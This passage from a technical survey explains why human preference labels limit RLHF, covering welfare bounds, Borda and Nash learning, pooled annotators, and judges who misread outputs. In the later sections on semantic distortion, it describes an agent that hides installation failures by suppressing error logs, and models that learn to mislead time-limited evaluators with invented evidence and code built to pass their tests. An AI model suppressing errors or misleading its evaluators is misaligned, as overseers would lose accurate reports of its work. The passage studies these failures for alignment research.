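| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 44% |
| 16.1 | 83% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 53% |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 60% |

B wins whenever c is below about 16. At that value, almost all of B's supporters choose B, so A gets half the labels only if five sixths of its own supporters choose A, which happens when 0.1c = log 5.

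For small c, the curve σ is almost a straight line, and A's share is close to

½ + (c/4) × (average utility of A − average utility of B).

Choice frequencies then measure the average difference directly. As c grows, the curve flattens at both ends. No one can choose B more than 100% of the time, so once a preference is strong enough, the labels no longer reflect any additional strength.

Only noise that depends on the size of the preference has this effect. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would lower A's share only from 60% to 56%, so A would still win.

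Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that developers can rely on inconsistency in people's choices to infer how strong their preferences are. The inconsistency may not track preference strength, and a developer would have to know the exact relationship in advance. Under some plausible relationships, the same choice rate can also come from large or small differences in utility. If people choose A over B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), they pick A 80% of the time whether the utilities are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.08 and 0.02.

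Knowing the curve that links utility differences to choices is not enough either. Unless that curve is a straight line, two populations can have identical choice frequencies and different average utilities, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. At c = 5, for example, A's 38% share could come from the population in the first table, where B is better by 0.26 on average, or from one in which every user prefers B by 0.10.

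### How much average utility the labels can hide

Gölz and colleagues calculated how bad this can get. In their model, many users with different utilities each make one comparison, and each follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with the same known c. Performance is measured by the welfare ratio, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy. (The literature calls this ratio "distortion", which has nothing to do with the term semantic distortion.) They prove that with unlimited users, no method can guarantee a ratio below

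(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

when there are many possible answers.

The proof uses a population whose labels split evenly on every pair of answers. For c = 10, suppose 31.6% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority chooses A almost every time, while the majority's preference is weak, so it chooses against A only 73% of the time. A therefore wins 0.316 + 0.684 × 0.27 = 50% of its comparisons. Each user values all the other answers equally, so comparisons among them also split evenly.

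Since every pair splits evenly, the labels would look the same if another answer had A's role. A method that chooses among m answers must give at least one of them a probability of 1/m or less, and that one could be the answer in A's role. The answer in A's role has an average utility of 0.316 and the others have 0.068, a ratio of 4.6. The method may still pick that answer by chance, which lowers the guaranteed ratio to 3.4 with ten answers and 4.5 with a hundred. Weakening the majority's preference further, and shrinking the minority to keep the split even, raises the ratio to the limit of 5.

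The next table shows values from Gölz and colleagues' formulas, first for the best possible method and then for standard RLHF without a KL penalty.

| c | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst-case ratio, best possible method | Worst-case ratio, standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

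A ratio of 2.53 means that the policy may deliver only 39% of the achievable average utility. More reliable labellers make the worst case worse, because their choices vary less, and that variation reveals how strong a preference is. Gölz and colleagues suggest that users might pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, which gives c ≈ 4.6 and a ratio of 2.34. They consider this quite reasonable for a worst case, though the policy could still lose more than half of the achievable average utility.

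The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to every user's utility for every answer would not change anyone's choices, but it would reduce the ratio in the example from 4.6 to 1.2. The absolute loss, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay the same, and for many purposes it is the more useful figure.

### Why standard RLHF does worse: Borda count

The gap between the last two columns comes from how RLHF turns choices into scores. As with a single pair, the loss is lowest where its slope is zero, so for each answer y the differences between predicted and observed choice frequencies must cancel out across its comparisons:

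average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y chosen over z).

The right-hand side is the average share of comparisons that y wins, called its Borda score after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they are ranked above. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the ranking follows the Borda count even when the labels come from people with different utilities. Their result requires a reward model that can give each answer any score.

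Nash learning from human feedback doesn't assign scores to answers. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. In the earlier example where uneven noise leads a Bradley–Terry fit to rank B first, the Nash policy always gives A, which narrowly beats both B and C. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the policy randomizes among answers.

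Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case ratio. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(c(u − v)) − ½ ≤ c(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(c) − ½)/c.

This inequality replaces the curve with straight lines, so we can average it over users. Let u be a user's utility from the Nash policy and v their utility from the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The average of v is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the average of u, and this factor equals the lower bound above. The proof for Borda count uses the inequality twice, so Borda count's guarantee is the square of this factor.

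But Nash learning can't recover preference strength that is missing from the labels. When there are only two answers, it picks the one most people prefer, as RLHF does. In the opening example, both methods pick A once c exceeds 16.

The difference becomes extreme when a KL budget, a hard limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy, makes some answers unreachable. In an example with three answers and c = 10, nearly all users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one user in 2,200 values B at 1 and the others at 0. A's average utility is about 0.1 and B's is 0.0005, and A wins 73% of direct comparisons with B. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.050% of the time compared with 0.035%) because of the few users who strongly prefer B. If almost every comparison in the data involves C, B ends up with a higher score than A.

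This does no harm as long as the policy can write C. But if the starting policy almost never writes C, a small KL budget keeps C rare, leaving mainly A and B. RLHF then picks B, although A is worth about 220 times as much. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with c in cases like this. Their construction requires the compared answers to be very different from those the starting policy writes, and they leave open how well RLHF performs when the two match.

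The labels in this example contain the right answer, since direct comparisons of A and B favour A. The loss is therefore part of the face-value floor for a learner that fits one set of scores. A different method could avoid it, whereas the floor in the coin-flip example applies to every method.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. A 51% win and a 99% win then become the same label, which discards any information the vote shares gave about the strength of the preference. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model trained on these labels ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, a voting rule known as Copeland's.

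### Pooled annotators with different standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Trained on everyone's labels, the chatbot stops mentioning the grant. This saves most users a few seconds but may leave a minority unable to afford college.

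Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails when some answers divide people more than others do, and the ranking can then be wrong. They also prove that without this condition, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited noise-free comparisons.

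They also show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with a percentile, the share of all answers that this person likes less, and then averages these percentiles across people. Someone who finds ten answers almost equally good therefore gives their favourite the same percentile as someone who finds only one of them useful.

Rankings like this can reward dishonesty. A labeller who likes A best and its closest rival B second can help A by voting for a poor answer C over B.

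The standard can also vary because the developer asked different questions. In HH-RLHF, annotators picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and a model trained on the combined data isn't told which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both. They then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer:

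| Training labels | Jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer to a dangerous request can be far worse than an unhelpful refusal, but each comparison produces only one label. The combined model's balance between helpfulness and safety therefore depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to collect.

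Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answer itself accounted for 89% of the variation in utility with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The lower figure is consistent with the combined labels' known mix of two standards. In a dataset of unknown origin, a low figure could just as well reflect noise.

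### One perfect annotator is not enough

The losses described so far come from disagreement between people or instructions. Zhao and colleagues prove that loss can also arise with a single annotator who never makes a mistake, because a model has to learn behaviors that work across many queries.

In Zhao and colleagues' model, pretraining gives a language model m capabilities, such as solving a problem directly or solving it with repeated checks. Later training only changes which capability handles which query. There are far more possible queries than the language model can tell apart, so it must treat many of them alike. They compare this to an election in which the queries are voters, the capabilities are candidates, and each set of queries that the language model treats alike is an electoral district. For any query, the annotator can state which of two capabilities gives the better response,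 but not by how much.

Here is one of their examples with numbers filled in, for three queries that the model can't tell apart:

| Query | Utility of capability X | Utility of capability Y | Utility of capability Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

Z is the best choice overall but is not the best on any single query. X wins four of its six comparisons and Z wins three, so X has the highest Borda score. X also beats Z on two queries out of three, so Nash learning would also choose X.

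By the general theorem, every combination of pretrained model and learning method has some utility function for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor of order √m. This holds even if the method can request unlimited noise-free comparisons during training.

A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 capabilities and ten equally common groups of queries that the model can't tell apart, each with a different favourite capability. In nine groups, every capability has a utility of about 0.01, so the favourite is barely better than the rest. In the tenth, the favourite has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The comparisons don't show which group has this strong preference. Using that group's favourite for every query would give an average utility of 0.109. But any method uses at least one of the ten favourites no more than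 a tenth of the time, and if that one is the tenth group's favourite, the average is at most 0.019. The ratio of the two averages is 5.7. With 10,000 capabilities and 100 groups, it is about 51.

Zhao and colleagues prove a larger loss, of order m, when the noise hides the stakes because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of two utilities. This result also allows some queries to matter more than others overall, while the √m result holds even when the utilities for each query add up to 1.

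The theorem depends on the model being unable to tell the queries apart. If it could recognise each query and pick the best capability for it, knowing the order of preference would be enough. The theorem also assumes that later training selects among existing capabilities rather than creating new ones. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence for this, including the finding that reasoning behaviours already appear in pretrained models, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is debated.

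Zhao and colleagues' main application is backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a problem, reconsiders an earlier step and tries again. They examined how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, solved mathematics and logic problems. A second model classified the vast majority of R1's backtracking as serving no purpose. They conclude that R1 can't predict when checking will help, so it checks nearly everywhere.

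Suppose backtracking makes an answer slightly more tedious on 90% of problems, which lowers its value by 0.02, and turns a wrong answer into a right one on the other 10%, which raises its value by 1. On average, backtracking adds 0.1 − 0.018 = 0.082. But a labeller who compares answers one problem at a time prefers the direct answer 90% of the time, and a model trained on those labels learns not to backtrack. A reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one would preserve the difference in size between the gain and the loss, which helps explain why training on checkable tasks encourages backtracking.

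Zhao and colleagues tested whether labellers penalise backtracking by pairing, for each of 50 questions, a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for human labellers, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of comparisons, both with InstructGPT's labelling instructions and with a minimal prompt. This is only indirect evidence about people. The test also left out cases where backtracking corrects a wrong answer, so it supports the claim that backtracking is penalised in each comparison but doesn't measure whether the gains from such corrections outweigh that penalty.

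### Would a more detailed reward model help?

A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that a more detailed embedding can make reward learning worse, because it exposes disagreements that no single set of scores can represent.

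A reward model's shortfall from the best possible prediction of the pooled choices splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss arises when answers that people treat differently have the same embedding and must therefore get the same score. The agreement cost arises when no set of scores fits the choice frequencies that can still be distinguished after embedding.

In one example, answer 1 beats answer 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two thirds of the time. A two-thirds win rate requires a score gap of log 2. The three gaps would therefore have to add up to 3 log 2, but score gaps around a cycle add up to zero. An embedding that separates all three answers has no embedding loss, but it still has an agreement cost because no scores can match all three win rates. The best available scores are equal, which predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

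Now suppose answers 1 and 3 have the same embedding. Averaged over the two, their win rate against answer 2 is exactly 50%, so giving all three answers equal scores fits the averaged preferences. An embedding loss of the same size replaces the agreement loss, so the total is still 0.057 per pair of different answers, measured in logistic loss.

Dong and colleagues report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, both on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. If a more detailed embedding keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one, a score that ignores the extra detail can reproduce the simpler model's predictions, so more detail can't raise the total when labels are unlimited and fitting is perfect. The increase they measured must therefore come from limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores, and it isn't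 a floor in the sense used here.

Their shortfall also measures only errors in predicting labels, not errors in recovering the latent target. In the opening example, two scores reproduce the 60% split exactly, so both parts of the shortfall are zero, yet the model still prefers the answer with the lower average utility.

### Typical losses, and whether average utility is the right target

The impossibility results describe the worst possible population or utility function. Real losses may be much smaller, especially when people agree on a favourite. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound that accounts for such agreement. Let G be the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite answer, minus the average utility of the best single policy for everyone. With unlimited labels, Nash learning loses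 at most (D − 1) × G compared with the best single policy, where D is the worst-case ratio in the table.

At c = 5, D is 2.53. If personal favourites would give an average of 0.80 and the best shared policy gives 0.75, the loss is at most 1.53 × 0.05 = 0.077, so the welfare ratio is at most 1.11.

Brodkey and colleagues also ran a test using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure average utility. For Nash learning, the welfare ratio in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, and a policy that could use group membership reduced it to 1.08. Four coffees are a much simpler problem than open-ended text, and the simulated choices follow the assumed noise model by construction. Still, the result suggests that ordinary disagreement lowers average utility far less than the worst case does.

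All of these losses are measured relative to average utility, which is a common target but not a neutral one. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts it for RLHF. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses it as a benchmark, and identifies which users gain and which lose when RLHF misses it. In the opening example, choosing A over B raises utility by 0.1 for each of 60% of users and lowers it by 0.8 for each of the other 40%.

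One objection to using average utility is that it ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. A target that accounts for equality would still depend on how strong preferences are, which the labels don't show, because an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient.

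Others may object to counting preference strength at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up utilities also assumes that one person's utility of 0.8 can be compared with another's 0.1, which pairwise choices cannot establish.

A developer could instead give each user one equal vote. A is then the right answer in the opening example, and noise-free labels identify it. But at c = 5, A's lukewarm supporters choose the other option so often that A gets only 38% of the labels. Noise therefore leads to the wrong answer under this rule, although it led to the right one for average utility, and collecting more labels would not correct the error.

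## Semantic distortion: what judges cannot see and what they read differently

So far, we have assumed that users know exactly what each answer is worth to them. Real judges often don't, because whether an output is good or bad may depend on information they can't see, on what the system does next, or on what the instruction meant.

### Hidden errors in an installation log

Suppose an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. A human evaluator sees only the session's log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so the log won't show if the CUDA installation fails. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) uses this case to study what RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened.

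The evaluator values the driver at 1 point, a working CUDA installation at 10, an openly reported failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. If the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks both are equally likely values this log at −2. A log that shows the driver and a CUDA error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. With a choice sharpness of 1, this evaluator picks the log without the error 88% of the time, even when the agent hid a failure and the outcome is therefore one point worse.

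If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options after installing the driver compare as follows:

| Agent's plan | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

With unlimited labels, the reward model learns the last column, and a policy trained on it suppresses errors. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability s values the silent log at 1 − 6s, which stays above −4 until s reaches 5/6. RLHF would therefore keep rewarding error suppression unless the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

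An evaluator's suspicion can also distort training. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log means the agent hid a failure values that log at −4.4, while an open attempt averages −2.5. RLHF then trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping looks like hiding a failure.

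Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of them occurs whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one for this reason, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The proof rests on an identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

A policy that RLHF wrongly prefers has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. It must therefore increase the evaluator's overestimation or reduce their underestimation. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator and doesn't require intent from the agent.

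A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could remove some, but not all, of this error by interpreting each choice based on what the evaluator thought had happened. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their values. True values of 11 for both cases then fit the labels exactly as well as 1 without suppression and 21 with it, and a learner that settles on the second pair will still suppress errors.

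Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, but in one of those three the labels also fitted other values, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. Part of the loss therefore arises because the learner takes the labels at face value and ignores what the evaluator couldn't see, while the rest remains for every learner that has only these labels.

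### Seeing everything and still misjudging it

People don't form a probability for every possible history of a computer session. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators watching a video praised a simulated hand that hovered in front of a ball because the hand seemed to be grasping the ball. A learner that modeled this illusion could attribute the praise to grasping.

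Their model also covers judges who see everything but lack the skill to assess it, such as someone reading a proof that is too hard for them. Suppose a reader values both correctness and clarity in a proof, and assumes that every clear proof is correct and every unclear one is wrong. If the reader values a clear proof 10 points above an unclear one, correctness might account for 9 of those points or only 1. Adding easy proofs that the reader recognises as clear but wrong makes it possible to tell how much each feature is worth. If the reader values these 1 point above an unclear wrong proof, clarity is worth 1 point and correctness 9.

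Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about the examples vary in enough independent ways to cover every combination of features that can occur. The judge doesn't have to assess the hard examples correctly, but the learner must know both what the judge believed and which features each output really has. Something other than the judge must therefore still determine whether the hard proofs are correct. Lang and Forré suggest extracting such features from the internal representations of large models, but they haven't tested this.

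### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write tests.

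| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before RLHF. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed all the tests an evaluator thought to try, even when it failed most of the official ones.

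The size of these effects is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only a short piece of it, and for 86–88% of questions that piece contained too little information to determine the answer. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. It had no way to become more accurate, so only its arguments could improve.

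Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer base model and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer set-up but without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from including the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they ran only small checks on the programming task, where the training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

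According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards the limited information as a realistic part of the design, since human judges can't check long documents either. On either view, the experiment shows that when the reward contains almost no evidence of correctness, training improves persuasiveness instead. It gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Only the Chatbot Arena version used a reward learned from pairwise preferences, and that is the version in which restoring the evidence made training work.

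Sometimes the evidence a judge needs doesn't exist yet when they choose. Someone who asks for shopping advice can rate how helpful it sounds, but not whether the product will do what they need. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. Models trained on immediate feedback scored higher on immediate satisfaction but lower on true utility and hindsight ratings.

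### What labellers expect the agent to do next

A labeller who watches a short clip of an agent may also judge what the agent will probably do after the clip ends. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, falling off is worth −50, and the inland road is worth 6. A labeller who expects the car to fall 2% of the time values the cliff road at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8 and prefers it. If the trained car actually falls 20% of the time, the cliff road is worth −2, which is 8 points less than the inland road.

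Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, turn this into a model of preferences. For two actions from the same starting point, it becomes

P(first over second) = σ(c[Q(first) − Q(second)]),

where Q is the total value the labeller expects if the agent takes that action and then carries on as the labeller imagines. The ideal beliefs are those whose labels lead to the best policy that training can reach. Labellers should therefore assume perfect driving only if the car can learn to drive perfectly.

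Suppose a labeller's Q differs from the ideal by δ for one action, and let g be the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − g)

compared with the best reachable policy. At δ = 0.2 and g = 0.9, the loss is at most 2. The proof assumes noise-free comparisons of single actions and a policy that can follow every label separately. The formula limits the damage but doesn't establish a floor, since a mistaken belief that leaves the order of the actions unchanged does no harm.

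When a labeller misjudges several actions, the paper keeps the same formula and uses the largest δ. The resulting bound is too small if the labeller underrates the best action and overrates the alternative. Two errors of 0.2 can then reverse a difference of almost 0.4, so the bound needs 2δ in place of δ.

In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues made agents move at random some of the time and generated preference labels that assumed different rates of random movement. Labels based on the true rate gave the best result for three of the four agents. The clumsiest agent, which moved at random half the time, had an average return of −7.4 with labels based on the true rate and −8.5 with labels that assumed no random moves. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with labels that assumed no random moves (3.1 compared with 1.5).

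They also tested whether beliefs change people's labels. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched nothing. Participants then compared 15 pairs of driving clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. Of the 259 people recruited, the analysis included 46 per group and counted only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

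People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group showed a stronger preference for caution than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The study supports the claim that beliefs affect labels, at least when a vivid video has just changed those beliefs, but it doesn't support the claim that ordinary labellers are badly mistaken about the agents they judge.

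These beliefs cause semantic distortion because the label doesn't record them. A labeller who expects the car to fall 20% of the time, and values a fall at −50, values the cliff road at −2. So does one who expects it to fall 2% of the time but values a fall at −590. Both choose the inland road equally often. If the trained car does fall 2% of the time, the first labeller's values favour the cliff road and the second's favour the inland road. We can't tell which is right from these labels, however many we collect.

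### One word, several scales

The question "Which reply is more helpful?" leaves open what counts as help. Suppose a user writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time. One reply explains the most common reasons for failing, another offers sympathy, and another gives the steps for booking a retest. Labellers will choose differently depending on whether they take "helpful" to mean informative, supportive or actionable, even if they agree on how well each reply meets each criterion.

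*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) works out the smallest error that such an instruction can leave. Its example is a prompt that asks for comments to be labelled toxic or safe but doesn't mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if personal attacks count, and safe if only literal insults do. The labels depend only on the prompt and the judge, so they are the same whichever reading the developer had in mind.

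The result is the earlier argument about two indistinguishable targets, applied to two readings. Suppose "informative" and "supportive" pick different winners on a share D = 0.2 of pairs. On each disputed pair, a model can agree with only one of the readings, so for any model

error under "informative" + error under "supportive" ≥ 0.2.

As before, identical labels mean that the two expected errors also add up to at least 0.2, so with any number of labels the larger one is at least

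D/2 = 0.1.

A learner can reach the bound by tossing a coin on every disputed pair, which gives a 10% error under either reading. If it instead copies labellers who all chose the informative reply, its error is zero when the developer meant "informative" and 20% when the developer meant "supportive".

Adding a third reading needn't raise the floor. Suppose any two of the readings "informative", "supportive" and "actionable" disagree on 20% of reply pairs. Each pair has only two replies, so at least two readings always agree, and each reading differs from the other two on 10% of pairs. A model that always follows the majority is wrong on 10% of pairs under each reading, which again equals D/2.

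The bound applies to any two readings, including far-fetched ones, so it matters only when the learner has reason to take both seriously. It also weakens as soon as the data depend on the intended reading. Anahtarci proves the more general bound

(D/2) × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two readings produce identical data and 1 if the data always reveal which reading applies. If the developer personally answers a few disputed pairs, TV can rise to nearly 1 and the floor almost disappears.

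Anahtarci used a small Qwen model as the judge and counted the inputs on which it gave substantial probability to more than one label. One prompt had enough such inputs to guarantee a positive error floor. The guaranteed floor was zero for a paraphrase of that prompt and for prompts that stated an exact rule, though a zero result doesn't prove that an instruction is unambiguous. Applying these figures to people would require separate evidence about how people read the instruction.

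### When a different procedure would remove the floor

Many of these error floors hold only for one way of collecting labels. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong about 41–43% of the time even before RLHF. But the correct answers also came from human judgement, by three to five people who read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the standard was an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people without time pressure, while the evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

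| Why the label misses the difference | Change to the procedure | When the change isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The log or screen omits a fact | Show the full record | The fact depends on later events |
| The judge can't check everything in time | Allow more time | The judge lacks the skill |
| The judge lacks the skill | Hire experts | No expert can tell either |
| The judge expects the wrong behaviour | Show typical recordings of the current agent | Training changes the behaviour |
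| The instruction has several readings | State the rule, or ask about each quality separately | The developer hasn't decided what should count |

Each change to the labelling process has to address the cause of the error. Experts who see only the installation log can't recover an error message that the agent suppressed, and a labeller given an extra hour still won't know whether the developer wanted information or sympathy. More evidence also helps only if people attend to it, a condition that is explicit in Xing's attention model.

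Dandekar and colleagues recommend periodically showing labellers recordings of the agent's current behaviour during training. The recordings must be representative, because showing only good drives would shift the labels just as effectively. In the installation example, an evaluator who learned how often installations with silent logs have failed could become suspicious enough to stop rewarding silent logs. Once the agent reports its errors, though, the same suspicion makes it look dishonest when it sensibly stops after installing the driver.

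Precise instructions make labels consistent, but consistent labels can still differ from what the developer wants. If the instructions define only literal insults as toxic, labellers will agree that a sarcastic personal attack is safe. That is an error if the developer wanted to protect users from personal attacks, and labellers who follow the instructions more closely will make it more consistently.

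No available judge can tell good from bad for some outputs, such as a proof that no reader can follow or advice whose effects will take years to appear, whatever instructions or time the judge is given. The error floor then applies to any method that learns only from these judges' choices, and the missing information must come from another source, such as a proof checker or a measured outcome.

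## Why labels alone cannot show which source is at work

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers about the safe dose of a painkiller, and each answer gets 500 votes. The answers could be equally good, one could contain a dangerous mistake that nobody noticed, half the people could want a short answer and half a detailed one, or most of them could have guessed. A developer would want to respond differently in each case, for instance by giving labellers a reference book if they missed a mistake, or by training the policy to adapt to each user if people want different things. But the labels are the same in all four cases, so the developer can't tell from them which case applies, even after collecting a million.

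### Close calls and hidden differences

A pair can be hard to judge because the answers are close in quality, or because the important difference between them is hard to see. Xing models both with one equation:

log-odds of choosing A over B = d + aΔ.

Here Δ is A's true advantage over B, as a labeller would judge it after taking in all the relevant information. The attention multiplier a, which is never negative, sets how strongly that advantage affects the choice. The default d is a pull towards one answer for other reasons, such as its position or format. The model draws on rational inattention, the economic theory that people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort. The more effort it takes to check an answer, the smaller a becomes, and at a = 0 the true advantage has no influence on the label.

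If 80% of labellers choose A, the log-odds are 1.39. All of these explanations fit exactly:

| A's true advantage Δ | Attention a | Default d | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1 | 0 | A is better, and labellers see it |
| 13.9 | 0.1 | 0 | A is far better, but labellers notice little of it |
| 0 | 1 | 1.39 | The answers are equally good, but A has the more attractive format |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.89 | B is better, but A's format outweighs that |

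The same construction works for a whole dataset. With any scores for the answers and any attention multipliers, the model reproduces every choice frequency if the default for each pair is set to its observed log-odds minus the attention multiplier a times the difference between the two scores. Even unlimited labels therefore can't rule out any set of scores. Xing notes that a bigger reward model or a Bayesian prior can't solve this on its own. A prior can favour one of two explanations that fit equally well, but if it favours the wrong one, no amount of data will correct it.

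This result depends on letting every pair have its own default. If a developer could rule out defaults, the majority on each pair would identify the better answer. The size of its advantage would still be unknown, because a large advantage that labellers barely notice produces the same labels as a small one they see clearly. An even split would mean that either Δ or a is zero.

Low attention is also expensive. Suppose there is no default, the developer knows a, and the only question is whether A is better than B by δ or worse by δ. For the chance of a wrong answer to be at most e in either case, the number of labels must be at least

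n ≥ 4(1 − 2e)² / (a²δ²).

With δ = 1 and e = 5%, this comes to about 4 labels at a = 1, 324 at a = 0.1 and 32,400 at a = 0.01. As with random flips, the error goes to zero as labels accumulate, unless a = 0. But a developer who doesn't know how small a might be can't say in advance how many labels are enough.

The bound also affects which pairs are worth labelling. Xing shows that the information per label shrinks with a², so extra labels on an evenly split pair add almost no information if the split is even because nobody can see the difference. The standard Bradley–Terry model would favour labelling such pairs, because it treats a label as most informative about the score gap when the choice is close to 50–50.

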